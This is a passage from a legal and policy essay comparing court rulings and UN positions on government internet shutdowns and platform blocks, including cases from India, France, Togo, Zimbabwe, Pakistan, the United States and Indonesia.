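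Narayan (2026), in *No Safe Harbour*, calls this reading strained, because text, images and code are forms of information, whereas a platform is where people store and exchange it. He adds that Parliament would have said so plainly if it had meant to create a power over a service with 150 million users. *Don't Shoot the Messenger*, a commentary by the Indian law firm Nishith Desai Associates, notes that the Act's definitions apply only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that people send messages through Telegram but do not send Telegram itself. In *Anuradha Bhasin*, the Supreme Court remarked that section 69A reaches particular websites but not the internet as a whole. That remark does not settle the matter, because a platform falls somewhere between the two. The critics' reading is more natural, though the definition does mention software and Karia was entitled to give that word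 some effect.

### The Delhi court's reasoning on necessity

Karia argues that the block was necessary because takedowns had failed. When Telegram removed a channel, its operators could open a copy under another name and redirect the old subscribers to it. Bots posted automatically, and usernames hid the operators' phone numbers. The ministry recorded that officials had asked Telegram for corrective measures at least 35 times since October 2024, over various kinds of misuse. The Delhi High Court concluded from this that narrower measures did not work on a platform built like Telegram. It treated the block's short duration as proof that the government had tailored it narrowly, and held that the block was the least restrictive measure available.

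The first conclusion goes further than the evidence. Repeated takedowns had failed, but Nishith Desai Associates list several stronger measures that the court did not examine. The government could have told Telegram to bar the people behind the scam channels from opening new ones, to hide exam-related channels from search, or to disable invitation links and forwarding for the networks it had identified. It could also have frozen the bank accounts that collected the money. The Delhi High Court had itself ordered Telegram to disclose the identities of channel operators in earlier cases. Some of these measures might also have failed, but the state has to show that they would have, and the judgment does not explain why.

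The ministry's order also included a further alternative to the full block, which was to disable message editing. This is the kind of limit on a single function that the Conseil d'État had suggested for TikTok. It was aimed directly at backdated leaks, though it would not have stopped anyone from selling fake papers. Karia upheld both measures together without asking how much the full block added once editing was disabled.

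He also did not weigh the benefit to the exam against the harm to the 150 million users, although he mentions them. His list of requirements ends with the least restrictive measure. Those who lost access included students, many of whom used Telegram to share study material. The benefit was uncertain. Telegram had told the government that it could not stop people from getting round the block with virtual private networks, and the operators of scam channels were probably better at doing so than most candidates.

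The court's decision is partly understandable. It ruled two days before the exam, and according to the judgment, Telegram mainly proposed more takedowns, which had already fallen short. There was also real fraud. Police in Ahmedabad had just arrested members of a gang that ran eight Telegram channels and had moved about 15 million rupees through fraudulent accounts. The ministry had met the company, tried takedowns first, given reasons and set an end date, which is more than many governments do. The judge might reasonably have hesitated to restore the service, but he could have refused interim relief and left the block's legality for a fuller hearing.

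Instead he gave a final ruling that other governments and courts in India can cite. Singh (2026), in *From Post To Platform*, thinks the holding on section 69A is defensible on the text of the statute but objects that the judgment gives no rule for where the power stops. The features Karia relied on, such as bots, usernames and large public channels, are permanent parts of Telegram. India also holds major exams throughout the year, including those for engineering colleges, the civil service and accountancy. As Nishith Desai Associates point out, the same reasoning could justify a block around each of them. Setting an end date for each block does not limit the number of blocks.

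### Comparing the two rulings

The two governments pursued different aims. In New Caledonia people had already died, and the French conditions require events that serious before officials may act without a statute. Section 69A sets a much lower threshold, but exam fraud is not among its listed purposes, so the Indian government had to argue that false rumours of a leak would cause panic and then disorder. The ministry did record widespread unrest after the May exam. The National Testing Agency, however, said the block did not affect the security of the new exam. The Internet Freedom Foundation, quoted in The Siasat Daily's *Leaks remain, activists say Telegram ban band-aid solution*, replied that in that case the government was only suppressing a rumour.

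The French government received more leniency on alternatives at the start and less afterwards. The Conseil d'État accepted that nothing milder was ready on the second day of a riot, without requiring the government to have first asked TikTok to remove videos, but it then expected the government to keep looking. The Indian ministry had dealt with Telegram over the exam for two weeks before it ordered the block. This shows that a block was not its first response, but officials also had time to design something better than takedowns. The Delhi High Court counted those weeks only in the government's favour.

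Both courts treated duration as decisive. Karia compared the six days with the date of the exam and found a close fit, while the French court compared the length of the block with the time needed to replace it with a milder measure. A fixed end date is easier to check, and it would have stopped the TikTok block from continuing after the emergency. But it gives no one a reason to look for a milder measure. Under the French rule, the Indian government would have had to spend the six days working out with Telegram how to keep scam channels from reopening, and it would have found it harder to justify another block at the next exam. An order could easily include both a fixed end date and a duty to lift the block sooner if a milder measure becomes available.

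The Delhi court also ruled faster. It reached a full decision on the fourth day of the block, when it could still have restored the service, while the French applicants waited more than ten months. Yet the French court examined the government's choice more closely. Speed may explain part of the difference, because Karia had only a day or two to assess technical claims about a platform's design. A court under that pressure can still ask the government which alternatives it tried, why it rejected the others, and what it will do before the block expires. Officials who had already considered these questions could write their answers in an afternoon.

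## The case that a blanket shutdown can never be proportionate

The TikTok and Telegram blocks left hospitals, banks and newspapers online, while a blanket shutdown cuts them all off. OHCHR and several UN experts therefore hold that no blanket shutdown can pass the proportionality test, so courts need not weigh the facts of each one. The Covenant does not state this rule. Supporters derive it from the proportionality test, and the UN documents they cite differ considerably in authority and wording.

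### The argument from lawful uses

The UN Human Rights Committee's general comment on free expression requires a government that restricts speech to show "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". David Kaye, then the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, relied on this requirement in *Amicus Curiae Submission Pursuant to the Inherent Jurisdiction of This Honourable Court*, his brief to the West African regional court, the ECOWAS Community Court of Justice. The case concerned Togo's two internet shutdowns in September 2017. When Kaye wrote to the government about the shutdowns, it neither denied them nor gave any substantive justification. The court ruled against Togo in 2020, but on the ground that no law authorised the shutdowns.

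During a riot, a government may be able to connect certain messages to the violence, but a blanket shutdown also stops messages it cannot connect, such as a pharmacist's order for insulin or a parent's arrangements to collect a child from school. Kaye calls cutting off the whole internet a "generic ban", which can never be the least restrictive means. His successor, Irene Khan, agreed in a 2021 report on disinformation, quoted by the Carter Center, that a shutdown is "an inherently disproportionate response" because it "blocks multiple other uses of the Internet".

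This argument is strong against a government that has tried nothing narrower, but it does not quite prove that every blanket shutdown fails the necessity step. The number of lawful messages a shutdown stops measures its harm but does not show whether a milder measure would have worked. Under the German version of the step, the shutdown passes if the milder measure is less effective, however many lawful messages the shutdown stops.

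The argument that a blanket shutdown is never proportionate therefore has to rest largely on balancing harms against benefits, and OHCHR documents many harms. People without a connection cannot call for help or warn each other of danger, so a shutdown meant to save lives also puts lives at risk. Shutdowns have delayed urgent medical care and deliveries of medicines, and in Somalia they disrupted aid workers' monitoring of assistance. OHCHR cites a World Bank estimate that shutdowns cost Myanmar nearly $2.8 billion between February and December 2021. But most of these harms grow with the length and area of the shutdown. A two-hour cut in one district does far less damage than ten months of disruption across a country, so balancing alone can hardly show that the harm always exceeds the benefit.

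OHCHR also requires that a restriction leave the essence of the right intact. A court applying this rule would not have to weigh a shutdown's benefits against its harms, because no benefit can justify destroying a right altogether. The rule fits a case like Kashmir, where people were offline for months, better than a shutdown that lasts a few hours.

A more practical defence of an absolute rule is that courts rarely get to test the facts in time. The #KeepItOn coalition recorded 931 shutdowns between 2016 and 2021. OHCHR reports that the official reason was unknown in 228 of them, and that in 138 the authority that gave the order had not been identified. Cases can take years, and some judges drop them once the connection returns. A phone company lawyer who receives an order at midnight can see whether it covers all traffic, but she cannot assess the intelligence behind it. However, an absolute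 rule will sometimes forbid a shutdown that would have saved lives.

### What the Human Rights Council has condemned

The UN Human Rights Council has 47 elected member states. Its resolutions are political statements, and ITPro's *UN passes resolution condemning internet shutdowns* correctly described the first one on shutdowns as non-binding. The free speech organisation ARTICLE 19, in *UNHRC*, called it a political commitment based on obligations that states already had. The Council appoints special rapporteurs, but they speak as independent experts, and Kaye's brief says that he neither sought nor received UN authorisation for his views. OHCHR is part of the UN's staff and reports to the Council. Courts may find its reading of the Covenant persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

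*The promotion, protection and enjoyment of human rights on the Internet* (2016), which the Council adopted without a vote, "condemns unequivocally" measures that intentionally prevent or disrupt access to information online "in violation of international human rights law" and "calls upon all States ...". It does not use the word "shutdown", and a government that considers its own shutdowns proportionate could support the whole text.

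The Council's 2021 resolution of the same title does name shutdowns. Its preamble strongly condemns their use to "intentionally and arbitrarily" disrupt access. Paragraph 11 "condemns unequivocally" measures in violation of human rights law, "including Internet shutdowns and online censorship", and again calls on states to refrain from and cease them. This could mean that every shutdown violates human rights law, or that the Council condemns only those that do. The word "arbitrarily" favours the narrower reading, since a text condemning all shutdowns would not need it. The vote also supports that reading. Forty-three states voted in favour and none against, with Cameroon, China, Eritrea and Venezuela abstaining. India was among those in favour, eighteen months after its Supreme Court had accepted that even a complete shutdown could be lawful.

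*Promotion, protection and enjoyment of human rights on the Internet* (2024) changed the wording again. Paragraph 9 "condemns unequivocally" measures in violation of human rights law "as well as other measures" that disrupt meaningful connectivity, and it now lists shutdowns among these other measures. Read literally, it condemns all shutdowns, lawful or not, and calls on states "to refrain from and to cease such measures". But the preamble still refers to shutdowns that "intentionally and arbitrarily" disrupt access, and now includes the blocking of communication platforms in that description. The Council adopted the resolution without a vote on 11 October 2024. If governments had agreed to give up shutdowns entirely, they would probably have said so more plainly, so the narrower reading remains safer.

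Some states have gone further than the full Council. Their joint statement at its 2023 summer session, published by the EU's diplomatic service as *HRC53*, calls on states "not to impose shutdowns, restricting civic space online", without limiting this to shutdowns that violate human rights law. The full Council has kept the ordinary test alongside its condemnations. Media Rights Agenda's *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Council unanimously condemned shutdowns, platform blocks and throttling. The same resolution asks governments to ensure that their national security and public order measures are necessary and proportionate.

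### OHCHR's 2022 report

In its 2021 resolution, the Council asked OHCHR to study shutdowns. The report it received the next year, A/HRC/50/55, is much stricter than the resolution. OHCHR defines a shutdown as any deliberate disruption of online communications that a government carries out or orders. The definition covers platform blocks and throttling as well as complete cuts, provided the measure affects a large number of people.

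The report rules out blanket shutdowns in paragraphs 13 and 66. The only exception it describes is for "targeted shutdowns of a communications service provided through the Internet", when no other means would be effective. Paragraph 63 is less strict. It accepts that human rights law "does not foreclose entirely" state restrictions on communications, but concludes that shutdowns "almost invariably" exceed the limits. The passages are compatible if paragraph 63 refers to targeted measures, but a government's lawyer will quote paragraph 63 alone.

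OHCHR does not define "blanket", and it is not always obvious which measures qualify. In September 2025, Nepal suspended 26 social media and messaging platforms, according to UN News (2026). Each suspension was a targeted measure, but together they removed many of the ways people communicate online. OHCHR had warned that banning even some individual platforms could do almost as much harm as a blanket shutdown.

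The report recommends that states refrain from every kind of shutdown. If they go ahead anyway, paragraph 67 sets six conditions:

- A clear and publicly available law must authorise the shutdown.
- The shutdown must be necessary to achieve a legitimate aim under human rights law.
- It must be proportionate and the least intrusive means available, and as narrow as possible in duration, area, and the networks and services it affects.
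- A court or another independent adjudicatory body must authorise it beforehand, to keep out political, commercial or other improper influence.
- The government must tell the public and the internet providers in advance, explaining the legal basis, scope and duration.
- The people affected must have access to meaningful redress, including timely proceedings in an independent court that can declare the shutdown unlawful even after it has ended.

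The first three follow Article 19(3) of the Covenant closely. Article 2(3) supports the right to redress by guaranteeing an effective remedy. Article 19 does not mention prior authorisation or advance notice, so a government could argue that these two are good practice rather than law. OHCHR makes no such distinction and wants states to "strictly adhere" to all six.

Requiring prior authorisation would make the biggest difference. The French prime minister and the Indian ministry both acted without it, and India's review committees review a suspension order only after it has been issued. A judge who sees the order first can refuse it while people are still online, before the case can become moot. After the TikTok block had ended, the Conseil d'État did issue the kind of declaration OHCHR wants, but it took ten months, which is not timely.

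Another UN expert, Clément Voule, the special rapporteur on peaceful assembly, regards shutdowns as "disproportionate by default". In *Ending Internet shutdowns* (2021), he argued that states should pass laws that prohibit shutdowns unconditionally and punish their use. He accepts that some governments sincerely believe a shutdown will help with public disorder, but he calls this a misconception and says they should negotiate with protesters instead.

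One treaty, the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for telecommunications), seems to permit what Voule wants to ban. It allows a member state to suspend some or all of its international telecommunication service if it immediately notifies the other members. Some governments have cited this as authority for shutdowns. Voule wants the agency to issue guidance rejecting that interpretation, and OHCHR answers that a state using the power must still respect human rights law. This is sound because permission under one treaty does not cancel obligations under another. Still, the provision makes it harder to claim that states have already agreed never to cut the network.

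### The Strasbourg cases on blocking

The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the states that appear before it, has ruled on blocking orders that hit the wrong websites. In *Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the authorities blocked all of Google Sites, including a student's academic website, in order to block one page. In *Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), the authorities blocked the applicant's site because it shared an IP address with a site they had banned. The court found a violation of freedom of expression in both cases.

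In a passage of *Kharitonov* that OHCHR quotes, the court requires that a blocking order "strictly targets the illegal content and has no arbitrary or excessive effects". It adds that an indiscriminate block aimed at illegal content interferes arbitrarily with the rights of people whose lawful websites it also blocks. If a government acts arbitrarily when it blocks one lawful site to reach an illegal one, it is hard to see how it could justify a blanket shutdown, which blocks every site, for the same purpose.

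The two judgments are the best support in binding law for the absolute position, but they do not establish it. Both governments were trying to suppress particular content, with no attack in progress, and neither had cut off a whole network. The court might treat a brief shutdown to save lives differently.

### A bomb and a phone

Suppose the police learn at noon that someone has hidden a bomb in a crowded district and will set it off by phone within the hour. They don't know where it is or which phone will trigger it. They want to cut all mobile service in the district for two hours.

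| Source | Would it allow the cut? |
|---|---|
| Council resolutions of 2016 and 2021 | Yes, if the cut complies with human rights law |
| Council resolution of 2024 | Probably, though paragraph 9 read literally condemns it |
| OHCHR | No, if the cut counts as a blanket shutdown |
| Khan, in the report quoted by the Carter Center | No |
| Kaye | No |
| Voule | No, under the ban he proposes |
| European Court of Human Rights | Undecided, but the wording of *Kharitonov* counts against it |

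Kaye clearly rejects blanket shutdowns, even in emergencies. His brief cites a joint declaration on conflict situations, signed by him and other experts, which says that communications "kill switches" can "never be justified under human rights law". Voule's position is less direct. His 2021 report treats shutdowns as a violation of the right of peaceful assembly, which doesn't cover emergencies such as a bombing, but the law he proposes contains no exception for them.

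OHCHR's answer depends on how it defines a shutdown. A cut affecting a few streets might not reach the "large number of people" the definition requires, and a cut in voice calls alone would fall outside it because it would not disrupt anything online. Yet disabling only the internet would not stop a bomb triggered by an ordinary call. The case of attackers who coordinate through a messaging app fits the report more easily, because OHCHR would allow blocking that app as a last resort.

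Even then, the police would have trouble meeting the six conditions. A duty judge could approve the order by phone in ten minutes, but advance notice to the public would also reach the bomber, who could set off the device at once. OHCHR makes no exception for urgent cases. It could have allowed the government to announce the shutdown as it began, which would still tell residents why their phones had stopped working and when service would return.

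Defenders of an absolute ban can reply that the police would rarely know just enough for a blanket cut to help. If they know where the bomb is, they can evacuate the area, and if they know which phone will be used, they can disconnect that number. A blanket cut is useful only when they know the method, the district and the hour but not the exact place or the person. It also stops residents from calling an ambulance and the police from sending a warning by text message. These points make the case rare, but not impossible. If the police were in that position, two hours without phones would be a small harm compared with the explosion, and a proportionality test that forbade the cut would be wrong.

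A state could also rely on derogation, which OHCHR's report does not discuss. But a single planned bombing would seldom threaten the life of the nation, so most governments facing one would have to justify the shutdown under Article 19(3).

The absolute rule therefore needs a narrow exception for an imminent attack on life. Governments might invent attacks to use this exception, but they would gain less by lying if each shutdown were limited to a few hours in a small area and only a court could approve an extension or a new order for the same place. Without that court requirement, authorities in Manipur issued 44 successive orders.

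## The case for leaving the decision to the security authorities

An exception for imminent attacks only works if someone can judge that an attack is imminent. Governments say the police, magistrates and ministries that deal with the threat should make that judgment, and that judges should rarely overrule them. Solicitor General Tushar Mehta argued this in the Kashmir case, and courts in India, Pakistan and the United States have accepted parts of the argument.

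### The Solicitor General's argument

According to Ramana's summary, Mehta told the Indian Supreme Court that the state's first duty is to protect its citizens' lives, limbs and property, and that the officers on the ground knew the situation best. He argued that magistrates may act on personal knowledge, and that those in Jammu and Kashmir knew of provocative speeches and of speculation that the region would lose its special status. He said they had never restricted movement in Ladakh and were relaxing the restrictions elsewhere as the threat fell. He took this as proof that they had considered each area individually.

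The petitioners said the state should have acted against particular agitators. Mehta replied that it was impossible to separate troublemakers from ordinary citizens. In *Babulal Parate*, an early ruling on Section 144, the Supreme Court had accepted a similar point about bans on gatherings. But it added that anyone affected could ask the magistrate for an exemption to do something lawful. That safeguard is much weaker in a blanket shutdown. A pharmacist who needs to order insulin would have to make her request in person, and the authorities would need a technical way to reconnect her alone.

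Mehta also argued that the Court should not apply its newspaper cases to the internet. Newspapers carry messages in one direction, while social media let people reply and reach many others at once, so targeted messages from abroad, false reports and faked images could set off violence quickly. Ramana partly answers this in paragraph 25 of his judgment, where he states that the wider reach or greater impact of a medium cannot justify denying the right to use it. Speed still matters at the necessity step, because it leaves officials less time to try milder measures. But this reasoning does not explain why the authorities also cut landlines, which people do not use to send faked images to large audiences. Kapil Sibal, for the petitioners, pointed out that the state had never shown why it needed to cut them.

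Finally, Mehta argued that the Supreme Court could not replace the officers' decision with its own, as a court hearing an appeal can. He said it could interfere only in limited circumstances, especially as the case concerned national security and nobody had accused the officers of bad faith. In his view, the officers should decide how much restriction the situation required.

### What deference means

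Deference means a court gives weight to an official's judgment, usually because the official knows more about the subject. A court can defer a little or a lot, and it can defer on one question while deciding another for itself.

In the invented messaging app case, suppose the police supplied the figures of 90% for a blanket shutdown and 70% for a platform block. A judge who defers on the facts accepts these estimates if they have some basis, but still decides whether the extra 20 percentage points justify cutting off the hospitals. A more deferential judge asks only whether the police had some relevant material and acted honestly. If no legal test applies, the police do not have to justify the shutdown to a judge.

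Indian judges have taken several of these positions, and Ramana quotes or summarises the main rulings. Under *Babulal Parate*, courts should give "due weight" to the magistrate's opinion, but a High Court can quash an order that the facts do not support. In *Om Kumar* (2001), the Supreme Court said that authorities have "a range of choices" and that courts decide whether the choice restricts rights too much. In its 2012 ruling on a police operation at Delhi's Ramlila Maidan, the Supreme Court said that judges should normally leave Section 144 orders alone unless the orders are patently illegal or politically motivated.

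Mehta's position is closest to the 2012 ruling. Ramana agreed with him that the Court does not sit in appeal, but still required facts that a court could check. That rule therefore does not settle how closely a judge should examine a shutdown order.

### Gujarat in 2015

The most deferential Indian ruling on a shutdown came before the Kashmir case. It arose from a law student's challenge to Gujarat's decision to cut mobile internet during unrest in August 2015. According to the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research group, the protest leader Hardik Patel had reportedly used WhatsApp to call a statewide strike, and the police cited rumours and the mobilisation of crowds. The cut lasted six days in most of the state and longer in Ahmedabad and Surat.

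In the Gujarat High Court's *Gaurav Sureshbhai Vyas v. State of Gujarat* (2015), Acting Chief Justice Jayant Patel wrote that the court would intervene only if the authorities had acted arbitrarily, or perversely and without any material. If they had considered relevant material, the court would not examine whether there was enough of it. The riots across the state easily met this test.

The student argued that the authorities could have blocked only social media. The judges replied that the authorities should normally choose the method, and that cutting mobile internet "may possibly be more effective" than blocking many sites one by one. They also declined to make a "microscopic examination" of individual websites. The mere possibility that a shutdown would work better is a weak reason to reject a milder measure, and the court did not ask the state to show that it had considered one.

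The ruling may not extend to a complete shutdown, because broadband and wi-fi had stayed on and the judges said that a complete ban "might stand on different footing". Krishnan (2016), in *Mobile Internet can be banned under S. 144 CrPC, says Supreme Court*, reports that the Supreme Court dismissed an appeal in February 2016, remarking that mobile internet could be banned for law and order. The Court did not hold a full hearing, so the dismissal adds little to the High Court's reasoning.

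### The request for 4G in Kashmir

Four months after the Kashmir ruling, the same three judges of the Supreme Court of India decided *Foundation for Media Professionals v. Union Territory of Jammu and Kashmir* (2020). The government was still throttling mobile data to 2G during India's national Covid-19 lockdown. The petitioners, who included an association of private schools, said that 2G was too slow for online classes and medical services. They asked the Court to restore 4G everywhere or, failing that, to confine the throttling to dangerous areas or order a trial of faster internet in some places.

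Attorney General K. K. Venugopal replied that courts should leave national security to policymakers. He added that security should prevail where it conflicted with fundamental rights. This second claim goes well beyond deference, because it leaves courts nothing to balance.

Mehta told the Court that there had been about 108 terrorist incidents since 5 August 2019, in which 30 civilians had died. The petitioners did not dispute these figures, which show a serious danger. But every incident happened while some restriction on the internet was in force, so the figures do not show that throttling reduced the danger. They also counted against a single rule for the whole territory, since 99 of the incidents had occurred in Kashmir province and only nine in Jammu.

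The judges found that the orders gave no reason for covering every district, and said that the authorities should impose restrictions only in places where they were absolutely necessary. They wrote that the petitioners' arguments would merit consideration in normal circumstances, but that the Court could not ignore cross-border terrorism. The Court left the throttling in place and sent the matter to a special committee of three officials: the Union Home Secretary as chair, the national communications secretary, and the Chief Secretary of Jammu and Kashmir. The committee was to consider the petitioners' alternatives and advise the territory's government.

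The Court explained that the ordinary review committee had only state-level members, while the dispute affected the whole nation. That justifies appointing more senior people, but not appointing only officials. The Union government was a party to the case and had just argued against restoring 4G. The Court also made a home secretary the chair, although the ordinary review committees exclude home secretaries.

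*Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases*, Mukhopadhyay's summary of the paper she wrote with Gupta, says the restrictions ended on 5 February 2021, 550 days after they began and almost nine months after this order. She accepts that the two Kashmir rulings nudged the government to restore some access. But in May 2020 the Court had the published orders before it and had found a defect in them, so it had less excuse than in January for not setting the government a deadline.

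### Pakistan's reversal

Pakistan's courts disagreed about whether officials could cut mobile networks without a formal emergency. At 12.27 am on 28 March 2016, during a protest in Islamabad, the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority told operators to block all mobile calls and data within 10 km of the city's D-Chowk square by 12.30. At 6.24 am it told them to restore service by 7. CM Pak, one of the operators, went to court.

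*IHC declares suspension of mobile phone service for security against law* (The Express Tribune, 2018) reports that Justice Athar Minallah of the Islamabad High Court held such suspensions illegal. He relied on section 54(3) of Pakistan's telecommunications law, which allows the government to suspend services once the president has proclaimed an emergency.

Justice Umar Ata Bandial reversed this in the Supreme Court of Pakistan's *M/o Information Technology and Telecommunications v. CM Pak (Pvt) Ltd* (2020). He read section 54(3) as covering long and extensive suspensions in a national emergency. Short local cuts before or during a particular event could rest on a different section, which lets the government issue policy directives on national security. It would be odd if officials had to proclaim a national emergency, which threatens many other rights, to protect one parade.

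The rest of the judgment is more deferential. Bandial still required the authority to act reasonably and fairly, but said courts should judge this "in the light of the threat that is anticipated" and otherwise intervene only to enforce the ordinary limits on delegated powers. He also called the company's decision to go straight to court "pre-mature and vexatious", because it should have complained to the government first.

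Tahir (2020) sums up her criticism of the ruling in her title, *Supreme Court of Pakistan grants federal government the power to arbitrarily restrict mobile services*. The ruling does not go quite that far, since an arbitrary shutdown would still fail the reasonableness requirement. But Bandial did not ask whether a smaller radius would have been enough, or whether the operators could have left voice calls on. The case also reached him as a dispute about a company's right to do business, and he does not mention free speech or people who needed to call an ambulance that night. His judgment is therefore weak authority on how a court should weigh users' rights.

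### The American powers and the secret protocol

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606) gives the American president wide power to close communications networks. The president may close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency. Closing wire facilities requires a state or threat of war, and this power ends at most six months after the war or threat does, or earlier if Congress decides. In both cases it is enough that the president "deems it necessary" for national security or defence. The section does not require him to try a milder measure first or obtain a judge's approval, but it does not exclude later court review.

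Congress added the wire power in 1942. A congressional committee argued that the military might have to close some facilities "without any delay whatsoever". It was referring to the delay of negotiating contracts with the companies, so its argument supports a power to give orders more than freedom from judicial oversight. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law describes the section as "little used and largely forgotten". Gigafact's *Does president have broad powers over communications networks during wars and emergencies* notes that some people now read it as an internet "kill switch", and that a bipartisan group of senators has proposed to amend it. The section does not mention the internet, and it is unclear which set of conditions would apply to a mobile network, which uses both radio and cables.

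The government has a separate procedure, Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303), for bombs that someone might set off by phone. Officials approved it in 2006, after the 2005 London transport bombings. A state's homeland security adviser, or the federal Department of Homeland Security, decides to cut mobile service. A federal coordinating centre checks that the request is genuine and asks a set of questions to determine whether the shutdown is necessary. Officials both ask and answer these questions. The centre then notifies the phone companies, whose participation is voluntary. A similar process restores service.

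In 2011, officials of BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, cut mobile service in four stations for three hours, which curtailed a protest over a police shooting. In July 2012, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, asked the department for the procedure and the questions. The department first said it could find no such document, then released one with nearly everything blacked out. A trial judge ordered disclosure in 2013.

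The government won *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Homeland Security* on appeal in the D.C. Circuit in 2015. American freedom of information law exempts law enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life. An official had sworn that criminals could use the document to impersonate the people who order or end a shutdown. Judge Judith Rogers accepted this, citing the court's "generally deferential posture" on national security harms and an "element of trust" in a sufficiently specific sworn statement. She also presumed that the coordinating centre knew it should restore service promptly. The department released more passages in July 2015, and the Supreme Court refused to hear EPIC's appeal in January 2016.

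The case was about access to a document, so it does not establish that a shutdown under SOP 303 would be lawful. The danger of impersonation is a good reason to hide phone numbers and verification codes, but a much weaker reason to hide the questions about necessity. The official did also swear that knowing when the government uses the procedure would help bombers. But while the questions are secret, nobody outside the government can tell whether they cover milder measures or people trying to call for help.

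### Who should judge necessity

Mukhopadhyay's main objection to leaving the decision with officials is that the executive becomes "the final judge in its own cause". This is a problem even when everyone acts honestly, because a home secretary has good reason to cut the network too often and for too long. People will blame him if he leaves it on and a riot spreads, but if he cuts it and the city stays calm, he can credit the shutdown, while the patients who could not reach a doctor are hard to count.

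Supporters of leaving the decision to the security authorities argue that judges lack the time and information to do better. They are right about time in the first hours. Pakistani operators had three minutes to carry out the order of March 2016, and service was back before most courts open. No judge could have held a proper hearing in that time, and requiring officials to always wait for one would sometimes lead to deaths. But within days, courts do have time to review an order. The Delhi High Court ruled on the Telegram block while it was still in force, though the French judge who refused interim relief against the TikTok block did not decide whether it was legal.

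Police officers and intelligence agencies do know more than a judge about who is planning violence, and a judge who replaced their forecast with her own would probably do worse. But the government can reduce this gap by showing the judge its evidence in private, as Mehta offered to do in the Kashmir case. An officer who knows about a threat is also not necessarily an expert on networks, so the Supreme Court was right not to treat the government's claim that it could not block only social media as conclusive.

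Officials have less of an advantage in judging the harm, because a court has to hear the people affected. In the 4G case, the petitioners filed a journalist's collection of testimony from doctors, teachers and students. The Indian rules do not require a home secretary to consult any such people before signing a suspension order. A judge in Delhi still knows little about a clinic in Srinagar, so Mukhopadhyay is too generous to judges in thinking that they are best placed to assess the harm.

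Many shutdowns are also for events known in advance. The Express Tribune's *SC upholds govt’s policy to suspend mobile services* describes suspensions in Pakistani cities as common practice on religious occasions such as Ashura, and governments set the dates of military parades and school exams. For these events, officials could take their plan to a judge weeks ahead, with the intelligence in a sealed file, and the judge could ask why they need a 10 km radius when the parade ground is much smaller.

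## Rulings that ask first whether the official had the power

Judges who take the fourth position on shutdowns first ask whether a law authorises the measure and whether the official who ordered it holds that power. If the answer to either question is no, the shutdown is unlawful however dangerous the situation was, and the court does not need to decide who understands the threat best. In human rights law, this is the legality step of the proportionality test. A national court can reach the same result without any argument about rights, because under ordinary administrative law an order is invalid if it goes beyond the official's powers.

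### Togo and the missing law

The clearest example from an international court is *Amnesty International Togo v. The Togolese Republic* (2020), decided by the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), which hears human rights complaints against member states. Seven organisations and a journalist, Houefa Akpeda Kouassi, complained about shutdowns in September 2017, during protests in Togo for presidential term limits. They described one cut around an opposition protest planned for 6 to 8 September, and a longer one that some 35 NGOs had reported in a letter. They said two major operators, Togocel and Moov, had gone offline, with orders to keep only government and diplomatic services connected.

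Togo did not deny the shutdown. It first asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that organisations are not natural persons and so could not be victims. The court answered that organisations can also exercise free expression. Togo then defended the shutdown on national security grounds. People had died in the protests, hate speech and incitement were spreading online, and the government said it feared civil war.

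In paragraph 38, the court calls internet access a "derivative right", meaning that it is not strictly a fundamental right but people need it to exercise free expression. Any interference therefore requires a law that specifies the grounds. The applicants said that no such law had existed in 2017, and that a later one could not justify what the government had already done. Togo then had to produce the law (paragraph 44). The court accepts in paragraph 45 that Togo's civil war argument "has merit" and that states may limit rights to protect national security, but only under a national law that sets the conditions. Togo lost because it had not pointed to such a law.

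The judges never asked how likely a civil war was or whether the government could have blocked less. Kaye had argued in his brief that a blanket shutdown can never be the least restrictive means, but the judges did not address this argument. They called the expert briefs instructive but said the parties had already covered the relevant points.

The court ordered Togo to pay each applicant 2 million CFA francs (about €3,050), prevent a repetition of the shutdown, and enact laws and safeguards that meet its duties on free expression. Togo had lost because no statute authorized the shutdown, yet the judges said very little about what such a statute would have to contain. They also refused, without giving reasons, to condemn a draft cybercrime law that the applicants said would let the government cut the internet whenever it wished, though a court may reasonably wait until a draft becomes law.

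### The wrong minister in Zimbabwe

On 15 January 2019, the second day of a national strike, internet providers across Zimbabwe cut off their customers. Econet, the largest, told subscribers that it was obeying a warrant from the Minister of State for National Security under the Interception of Communications Act. Zimbabwe Lawyers for Human Rights and the local chapter of the Media Institute of Southern Africa went to the High Court the next day.

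Kubatana's *The Internet Shutdown* (2019), an analysis by the Zimbabwean legal monitoring group Veritas, explains that the case was decided on the point that the security minister, Owen Ncube, had no powers under the Act. Section 6 gives those powers to "the Minister", which section 2 defines as the transport and communications minister or another minister to whom the President has assigned the Act. In October 2018 the President had reserved the Act for himself. The intelligence service admitted this in its own affidavit, and also admitted that Ncube had issued the directive.

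Justice Owen Tagu heard the case on 21 January. The applicants' lawyers asked him to decide it solely on whether the official had the power to issue the directives. The government's lawyers had no answer on this point, and he decided the case without hearing oral argument on any other. He suspended the directives, ordered the operators to resume full service, and gave the government ten days to argue against a final order. The operators restored service that day, according to Kubatana's *Internet Service Restored After Zim Court Overturns Blockade* (2019).

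The applicants had also argued that a power to intercept messages does not include a power to stop them. If Tagu had accepted this argument, nobody in the government could have ordered another shutdown under the Act. He did not, and ministers soon claimed that the Act allowed shutdowns as long as the correct official ordered them. Solomon Kembo, president of the Internet Society's Zimbabwe chapter, told Global Voices (2019) that the government might impose another blanket shutdown through the "correct" office.

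### Papua and the limits of a content law

In August 2019, after racist abuse of Papuan students in the Javanese city of Surabaya, protests in Indonesia's two Papuan provinces turned into riots. The government throttled the internet in parts of both provinces for seven and a half hours on 19 August. From 21 August to 4 September it blocked mobile data or cut internet access completely in 42 cities and districts, and kept the restrictions in six of them until 9 September. These dates come from the court's orders, as reproduced in *Jakarta PTUN Declares Termination of Internet Access in Papua and West Papua* (2020) by SAFEnet, a digital rights group and one of the plaintiffs.

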